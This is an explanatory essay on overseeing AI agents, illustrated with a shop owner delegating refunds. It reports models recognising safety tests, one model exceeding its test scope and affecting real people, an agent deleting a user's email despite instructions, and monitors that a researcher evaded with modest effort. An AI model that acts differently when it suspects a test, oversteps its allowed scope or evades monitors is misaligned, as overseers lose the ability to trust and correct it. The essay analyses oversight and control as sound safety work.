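Some failures are so rare that a random sample will probably miss them. If each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in just one transcript, about one in 120 million of the transcripts the company scanned contained an incident. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four.

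Errors aren't always rare, however. If an agent's 50% time horizon is a week, it fails half of its week-long jobs, so anyone who assigns them will find many errors. The danger comes when an agent succeeds at a long run of small jobs and is then given a large one of a kind it hasn't done before.

### Agents that suspect a test

The owner's trial on 149 old refunds, in a test copy of the shop's system, is good evidence only if the agent behaves the same way with real customers.

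The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, had already listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

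When a model suspects it is being tested, outsiders find it hard to tell why it behaved well, even if the suspicion didn't change its behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs during an AISI cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

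In the worst case for the shop, the agent is careful when it suspects a test and careless otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of the 149 trial refunds, only about six would show how it treats real customers. The agent is unlikely to be that suspicious of a refund for a broken mug, and no evidence suggests that agents handle refunds this way. Still, the owner should give more weight to a sample of real refunds than to a perfect score on the test copy. A spending limit enforced by the payment company works whether or not the agent suspects a test.

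### Results that software can check

These concerns matter little for some work, such as proofs that software can check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof had been translated into Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument.

Anyone relying on this proof must confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, and trust the program that checks the steps. They don't have to follow the argument, stay alert through hundreds of pages, or know whether the model was honest. A model that suspected it was being tested would still have needed a valid proof. If next year's models write proofs ten times as long, a computer will do most of the extra checking.

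This is the best case for reviewing work afterwards. Watching the model produce the proof would not have made the proof more reliable, and stopping the model to approve each step would only have slowed it down. With a checker this strict, people can safely accept work from an agent far more capable than they are.

The person still has to state the problem correctly. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the conjecture long before the models proved it, but a shop owner who asks for free delivery above $50 may not have decided whether to count the total before or after discounts. If somebody wrote the wrong version into a formal specification, software could prove that the checkout met it, and customers whose discounts brought their total below $50 would still get free delivery by mistake.

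Most of the shop's work can't be put into such a form. Software can confirm that an $18 refund doesn't exceed the price of the mug and that the payment went to the card used to buy it, but it can't confirm that the mug was broken or that refusing a doubtful claim is worth losing a regular customer.

Advice is even harder to evaluate. If an agent recommends stocking 200 cast-iron pans and 140 sell by Christmas, the shop owner knows how many pans sold, but not how many casseroles she would have sold from the same shelf. She also sees the sales figures only after she has spent the money.

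In a negotiation, the most useful fact usually stays hidden. Suppose an agent bluffs about a rival offer and gets a wholesaler down from $11 to $9 a pan. The contract shows the $9 price and the trace shows polite, competent messages, but neither shows whether the wholesaler would have accepted $8 or whether the bluff will make next year's negotiation harder.

Owners can still leave some of the checking to software. A program can reject any contract above an agreed price or longer than a year, so a person only has to judge the agent's bargaining. This gives her less to read, though what remains is the difficult part.

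### Designing agents around the person

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. People who delegate demanding work have fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt an answer or compare explanations. Beginners may never learn to do the work they are meant to check, and experts rely too heavily on AI when working just outside their own field.

One recommendation is that developers build in deliberate friction at important moments, along with displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. Employers should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills.

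Decades of automation research, going back to Bainbridge's work on operators who had only watched, support the worry that people lose skill. The evidence about AI is newer and weaker. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity, but these findings don't show that such people would miss a wrong refund a year later.

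Better displays don't reliably make people better at checking agents' work. The redesigned trace in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them find more errors. Designers might not notice such problems from user feedback. According to Mitchell and colleagues' review, people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them, so a product that users like may still be making them less critical. Designers should measure how many planted errors people catch and be wary of satisfaction scores.

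Keeping up skills takes little time in a small business. The owner could handle every twentieth small refund herself without seeing the agent's answer. At 150 small refunds a month, she would handle seven or eight, which would take about 40 minutes at five minutes each. She would also get an independent answer to compare with the agent's. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, and for website code she would first have to learn the skill.

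If developers train models on people's approvals, careless approvals could teach future agents that poor work is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback loop is possible. Developers therefore have good reason to keep habitual clicks on "allow" out of training data.

What these measures can't do is reduce the volume. A well-rested expert with an excellent display still can't read nine million transcripts.

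### Staying able to intervene

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action, and it advises governments against requiring such approval. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its testers' poor record with dangerous commands supports this argument.

Effective oversight requires people to notice a problem and be able to intervene. The January incident went undiscovered for seven months, so even an excellent stop button would have made no difference during that time. Summer Yue noticed her agent deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone.

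Part of Anthropic's answer is for the agent to point out problems itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps with the shortage of attention because the person can do something else until a question arrives. But an agent can ask only about doubts it has, so one that confidently misreads "free delivery above $50" will finish the checkout without asking. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

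This approach therefore works well for programming, where tests and version comparisons help people notice errors. It works much less well for the drafted lease, because the customer may not discover a bad clause until a dispute two years later.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that people oversee agents mainly by planning beforehand and learning afterwards. In their proposal, the person overseeing an agent writes a "normative agenda" that sets out rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case over to them.

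Philosophical work on meaningful human control provides two conditions for judging an oversight arrangement. The tracking condition is that the agent's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands it and is properly placed to take responsibility for it.

An agent can respond correctly to small reasons while missing larger ones. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but ignores its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The shop's agent might likewise apply the returns policy perfectly to a customer of 20 years whose parcel arrived on the day of a funeral. A new employee would learn from colleagues that the shop bends the rules in such cases, but an agent doesn't, so the owner has to write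 it down.

This approach copes better with growth than any other that relies on a person, because one page of rules can govern 50 agents as easily as one. It doesn't require her to be quick or to stay alert for hours, either. But a great deal can go wrong between her intentions and the agent's behaviour, and Baum and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. At the shop, they might look like this:

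- **Specification.** She forgets to mention wholesale customers.
- **Translation.** She writes "be generous with regulars", and the software turns it into a 50% refund for anyone with two orders.
- **Compliance.** The agent has the right rule and breaks it.
- **Inspection.** The trace shows the mistake, and she doesn't see it.

Agents' failure to follow written rules is a serious concern. Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for permission, and Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of its test. Written rules therefore need to be backed by permissions and limits that the agent can't override. Inspection is still difficult, because the owner has to find out what went wrong to revise the rules but can read only a fraction of the traces. Planning reduces how often she needs to inspect them but doesn't eliminate the need.

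### AI monitors and who checks them

When there is too much for people to read, other AI systems can read it. According to UK AISI, developers typically have one advanced agent review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The monitor can do this live or afterwards. Boredom doesn't affect it as it does human reviewers, and it can read a million transcripts more cheaply than any human team could.

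How well oversight works depends partly on the agent being watched. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. AISI interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report on how oversight might erode, and has since tracked the properties relevant to oversight in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that a researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company could get past them with modest effort, but judged that current models would find this very hard.

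Monitors also create work for people. Claude Code's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If a monitor flagged harmless actions at that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would get about 4,000 false alarms daily. A second monitor could sort the alarms, but someone would then need to know how accurate it is.

Adding monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent. If both run on the same model and share its blind spots, they may still miss nearly 10%. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and its August risk report includes a section where Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude is not an independent reviewer in either case, though it may be a very capable one.

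Outside reviewers can help if they have access to enough information. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited abilities will not hold for long if those abilities grow as quickly as METR's own measurements suggest.

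The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it removed nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened internet access, redesigned the tests and began monitoring them as they ran. The limits on access work even when a monitor misses something.

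The owner can check a monitor without reading everything it reads. She can plant mistakes in the test copy to see how many it catches, and review a sample of the real refunds it passes. If it catches 19 of 20 planted mistakes one month and 12 of 20 after an update, she should go back to approving refunds herself until she knows why. Planted mistakes can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant, so for actions where a single miss would be ruinous, she should withhold the tool from the agent or make the decision herself.
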